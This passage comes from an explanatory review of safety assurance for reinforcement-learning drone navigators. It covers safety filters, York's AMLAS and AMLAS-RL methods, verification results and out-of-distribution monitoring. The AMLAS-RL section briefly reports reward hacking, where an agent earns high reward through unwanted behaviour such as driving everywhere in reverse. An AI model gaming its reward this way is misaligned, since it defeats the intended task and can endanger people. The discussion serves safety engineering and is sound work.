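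Rahmadiansah proves that, under certain conditions, a drone following the rule never gets too close to an obstacle. The filter must have data on every relevant obstacle and on the drone's own position and speed. The drone must be capable of the acceleration the rule requires. It must also start slowly enough that h′ + α₁h is not negative. For the drone in the example, this value is −12 + 8 = −4 at 2 metres per second, so the proof does not cover it.

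Zhang and colleagues, whose drone flew through forests, combined this kind of filter with a policy trained by PPO. Their network receives a depth image, the drone's motion and the direction of the goal, and sets the thrust and tilt 100 times a second. The filter finds the nearest obstacle point in the camera data and adjusts the command if necessary, which takes less than 0.4 milliseconds. They tested the same policy with and without the filter in eight unfamiliar simulated scenes, making 400 flights at each speed.

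| Target speed | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 84.5% | 88.75% |
| 5 m/s | 94% | 100% |
| 7 m/s | 52.25% | 75% |
| 9 m/s | 37.25% | 47.5% |

The filter changed the command in about 13% of steps. It helped at every speed, but more than half the flights at 9 metres per second still failed. The perfect score at 5 metres per second is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.75%, by the same calculation as before. In a separate set of 160 flights through 16 other scenes, also at 5 metres per second, the success rate was 96.25%. The researchers report four failures in 120 indoor flights with the real drone, all at 5 or 7 metres per second and in the more cluttered layouts.

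A filter also cannot find a way out of a dead end. Zhang and colleagues think that most of their failures at 3 metres per second came from drones getting stuck, and that the filter may have contributed by cancelling some of the drones' forward movement. They had more success when they changed the training to reward progress along the shortest open route instead of progress in a straight line towards the goal. This raised the success rate at 5 metres per second from 35% to 67.75% before they added any safety measures. On the York grid, blocking forbidden moves would likewise prevent crashes, but some of the flights that would have crashed might then run out of time.

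A filter also cannot avoid an obstacle that the sensors have not detected. When Zhang and colleagues added moving obstacles to the simulation, 64 of 100 flights succeeded, and most of the failures involved obstacles approaching from a blind spot. On the York drone, a filter that used the shared obstacle data would miss the same pillar as the recommender and the override.

Filtering a policy's actions can be ineffective even when the software allows for sensor errors. Zongo and Wei estimated the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with their unreliable position data. Using this estimate to filter the policy's actions made almost no difference, which they attribute to a filter that looked only one step ahead and interfered with manoeuvres the policy had learned to carry out over several steps. Giving the policy the estimate as its input cut violations by 90% on average, although it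 increased them from 0.02 to 0.08 per run when the positioning was accurate. They add that a filter on actions may still be better where regulators require a formal safety case, because it can provide a guarantee that does not depend on what the policy has learned.

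## How the paper's approach compares with York's AMLAS methodology

Hodge and colleagues proposed in June 2020 that a safety case for the navigator would need evidence about its training, the learned model and the whole drone. They gave no detailed procedure for collecting that evidence and building an argument from it. Eight months later, York published such a procedure in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which sets out six stages for building a safety case for a component that uses machine learning.

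The drone paper therefore does not mention AMLAS. Hawkins is an author of both, but Hodge and Alexander did not co-write AMLAS. The University of York and the Lloyd's Register Foundation paid for AMLAS through their joint Assuring Autonomy International Programme. (The Centre for Assuring Autonomy, on its page *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, gives 2022 as the launch year, but version 1 carries the date February 2021.)

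### The six stages

In AMLAS, the assurance work runs alongside the development of the component. Hawkins and his co-authors illustrate much of the methodology with a system that detects pedestrians for a self-driving car.

1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must place pedestrians at the crossing in their correct positions.
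2. **Requirements.** They translate this into something a developer can measure. The box that the detector draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would fit.
3. **Data.** They specify what the data must cover and collect three separate sets, for development, for the developers' own tests and for verification.
4. **Learning.** Developers train candidate models, record the reasons for their choices and pick the model that best meets the requirements.
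5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers test that model on data the developers have not seen, or prove properties of it mathematically. Every requirement needs at least one such check.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model in the real system, test the combination in realistic scenarios and monitor it in use.

Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a diagram with blanks for the system's details. The top claim is that the component meets its safety requirements in a defined environment. Narrower claims appear below it, such as that the training data are sufficient, and each needs support from evidence or further claims. The diagram also shows critics which assumptions the argument depends on.

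The developers may have to return to an earlier stage after a bad result. For example, if the detector makes more mistakes in bright sunlight, they may need to collect more sunlit images and retrain it.

### The drone study, stage by stage

AMLAS did not exist when Hodge and her colleagues did their work, and safety was only one part of their paper on navigation. Comparing the paper with AMLAS still helps identify what a full safety case would have to add.

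| Stage | What the drone study supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | A hazard analysis and a requirement never to plan a collision | A stated level of acceptable risk |
| Requirements | The same requirement, unchanged | A measurable version |
| Data | A discussion of coverage and rare cases | A list of situations that the layouts must include |
| Learning | Training settings and a comparison of navigators | A choice of navigator based on the safety requirement |
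| Verification | Tests on 2,000 fresh layouts in each setting | An independent team and a count of crashes |
| Deployment | A list of the simulator's assumptions and a plan for flights | Integration tests and monitoring in use |

The study also lacks an explicit argument structure linking the evidence to the requirement, so readers have to work out which test result supports which claim.

At the scoping stage, AMLAS lets engineers set a lighter requirement for a learned component if other parts of the system provide protection. The drone has an override and may have a human pilot, so a "never" requirement may be stricter than necessary. Before relaxing it, the engineers would have to account for the obstacle data that the recommender and the override share, and for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily.

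A measurable requirement might be that the navigator recommends a blocked cell at most once in 100,000 moves. Under AMLAS, developers must also set a requirement for robustness, meaning good performance on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. For the drone, this could be a second limit for when some obstacle readings are wrong.

Hodge and her co-authors say it is difficult to compare the quality of one set of 2,000 layouts with another. AMLAS offers a partial solution. Its example of a system that reads road signs lists 43 types of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. A team can then look for gaps in its data, such as no pictures of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. A similar list for the drone could combine the density of obstacles, the depth of dead ends and the distance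 to the goal.

The fresh layouts do provide some of the separation between training and testing that AMLAS calls for. The simulator generated the test grids at random, so nobody could have tuned the navigators to individual grids. However, AMLAS also calls for verification data chosen by people looking for realistic ways to push the model to its breaking point, and random generation does not target weaknesses.

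PPO8 crashed in the simulator, so it would have failed the developers' own tests at stage 4 of AMLAS. Hodge and her colleagues would then have had to improve the navigator or reconsider the requirement before handing over to a verification team.

For deployment, AMLAS describes a six-month hospital trial in which clinicians receive a computer's diagnosis but make the decision themselves. The drone team similarly plans for a human pilot to fly with the navigator's advice. Both arrangements let people observe the system's mistakes while someone can still overrule it.

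### Why reinforcement learning fits AMLAS poorly

Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. They suggested that its guidance, particularly on safety requirements and data, might also benefit RL. In the journal version of AMLAS, Paterson and colleagues still listed RL among the kinds of machine learning that needed further work.

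They do report one use of AMLAS on an RL system, the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. The first two stages were the hard part because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together what counted as unsafe treatment and how the system's recommendations could contribute to it.

In July 2025, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, again including Hawkins, published an adaptation called AMLAS-RL in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. They identify two main difficulties.

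First, RL has no fixed dataset. An assessor can inspect labelled images before training begins, but an RL agent generates its data by acting, and the data change as its policy changes. AMLAS-RL therefore replaces the three datasets with three plans, for training, the developers' tests and verification. An independent team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers. The data requirements now apply largely to the simulator, which has to reproduce real movement, cover the operating environment and give the agent the same kind of input as the real sensors.

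The second difficulty is that safety depends on sequences of actions. A tester can compare a detector's box around a pedestrian with the correct box, but a command to turn left may be neither right nor wrong until the vehicle's next actions are known. The York grid is a partial exception, because moving into a blocked cell is wrong whatever follows, so a tester can judge each move separately. But escaping from a dead end takes a sequence of moves, and so would stopping a real drone, which has momentum.

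Imrie and colleagues also warn against using the reward to measure safety. The reward shows whether the agent is learning, but an agent can earn a high reward through unwanted behaviour (reward hacking). Their example is a delivery vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load. They therefore want the verification team to measure the dangers directly. The drone study also needed direct measurement, because its average rewards did not show the number of crashes.

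### A vehicle that passed its random tests

Imrie and colleagues demonstrated AMLAS-RL by training a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle. It has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or spending long in any of eight unsafe zones. Three rings of 16 sensors measure its distances to the goal, the zones and the obstacle, and the policy sets the speed of each wheel. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step.

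The developers trained it with an RL algorithm called deep deterministic policy gradient, which suits continuous actions such as wheel speeds. They rewarded it for getting closer to the goal and penalised it for collisions and time in unsafe zones. After the developers had run 1,000 trials, the verification team ran 500 more with random positions, then 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle.

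| Measure | Target | Developers' tests | General verification | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle met every target in the random tests but missed two when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues concluded that it had failed verification and recommended going back to stage 3 to reconsider the training and test plans.

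Random tests can miss a weakness like this because uncommon situations have little effect on an average. Suppose one random start in 50 is very close to the obstacle. If a vehicle succeeded 60% of the time elsewhere but always failed from those positions, its overall success rate would fall by only 1.2 percentage points. The drone's random layouts had the same limitation because they rarely contained deep dead ends.

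The evidence for this weakness is mixed. In the targeted trials, 144 of 250 vehicles reached the goal, six short of the target, a gap that could easily be chance. The collision rate was almost the same as in the developers' random tests. The clearest change was in time spent in unsafe zones, which rose by about half compared with the general verification.

The general results are not conclusive either. With 500 trials, the 60.8% success rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the true rate could be below 60%. The safety requirement also limits the drone to 20 steps in unsafe zones on any one mission, but the test results give an average across missions. If the drone spent 31 steps in the zones on half the missions and none on the rest, the average would be 15.5, yet half the missions would break the limit.

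The verification team also used model checking, which calculates the probability of each outcome from a simplified mathematical model. They estimated the model's probabilities from 5,000 simulated trials. Model checking gave a 60.4% chance of reaching the goal, 17.52 steps in unsafe zones and a 5.8% chance of collision, close to the results of the random tests.

The published formulas for this check mistakenly swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as printed they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results evidently use the intended meaning. Under AMLAS, teams are supposed to justify in writing how they translated each requirement into a formal property, and a reviewer of that justification would have a good chance of catching the swap.

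A 10% limit on collisions is very loose, but a tester can at least check it. The drone paper's published figures don't show whether PPO8 meets even this limit on the most crowded 32×32 grid, since they put its crash rate there anywhere from about 2.6% to 13%.

AMLAS-RL and the drone paper cover several of the same issues, including simulator realism and the choice of test cases. But Imrie and colleagues do not cite the drone paper, so there is no evidence that their method developed from it. They demonstrated the method only in simulation and stopped before the deployment stage, although they plan to repeat the demonstration with a physical robot.

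### Hodge's later work on changing environments

Hodge has since worked on drones for mines, where some of the earlier paper's assumptions fail. *Safety assurance challenges for autonomous drones in Underground Mining Environments* (Ryan, Badyal and colleagues, 2024), which she co-wrote, considers a piloted drone that loses contact while inspecting newly blasted tunnels and has to return by itself. The drone does this with conventional control software instead of a learned policy.

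The 2020 paper's two fallbacks for a trapped drone, landing and retracing its path, are both harder in this mine. Landing is hazardous because a damaged battery could ignite methane or coal dust. To retrace the path, the team's first version recorded the pilot's commands and reversed them, but the drone drifted off course in simulation. Falling rock could also block a route that had been clear on the way in. The team concluded that the drone needed to work out its position as it flew, with the help of reflective markers on the tunnel roof.

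Ryan and her co-authors began by describing the environment in detail, then analysed the hazards and derived requirements for both the software and the staff. For example, if the drone cannot find a way back, it should try to reach the nearest marker and hover, landing only if contact does not return before its flying time runs out. They aim to make the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, the standard in UK health and safety regulations. This gives engineers the kind of acceptance criterion that the 2020 study lacked. They also had trouble showing that a simulation was realistic enough, and their indoor test space could not reproduce the mine's harsh conditions.

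In the University of York's *Spotlight profile* (2024), Hodge explains that changing environments make assurance hard because designers cannot know in advance everything a robot will meet, yet it must respond safely to all of it. Weather and daylight vary, people move about, and new buildings and roads appear. The drone study avoided this problem by using only stationary obstacles. Hodge and her co-authors called that a first step and planned to repeat the training and the safety work for changing environments.

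*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews methods for detecting when a system meets something unlike its training data, both at each stage of development and in operation. Paterson and Habli also co-wrote AMLAS. Like AMLAS, the development process in the review requires independent testers and a safety case that engineers maintain for as long as the system is in use.

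They distinguish several ways in which a system can face inputs it can't handle. A car built for Europe might encounter a Chinese road sign, which is outside the environment its designers intended. It might encounter a European sign that was too rare in the training images for the model to learn. Or the training settings that gave the best overall score might have left the model unable to recognise a particular sign. Faulty equipment can also change the data, as when a camera starts producing blurred images.

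A monitor that detects such inputs could warn the pilot or trigger a safe response, which would provide part of what the drone study lacks at the deployment stage. But a monitor that checked only the navigator's six inputs would often miss the most dangerous error, an undetected pillar, because it produces the same normal value as a free cell. The monitor would have to examine the raw sensor data, where it might still detect dust on a lens or a failing detector.
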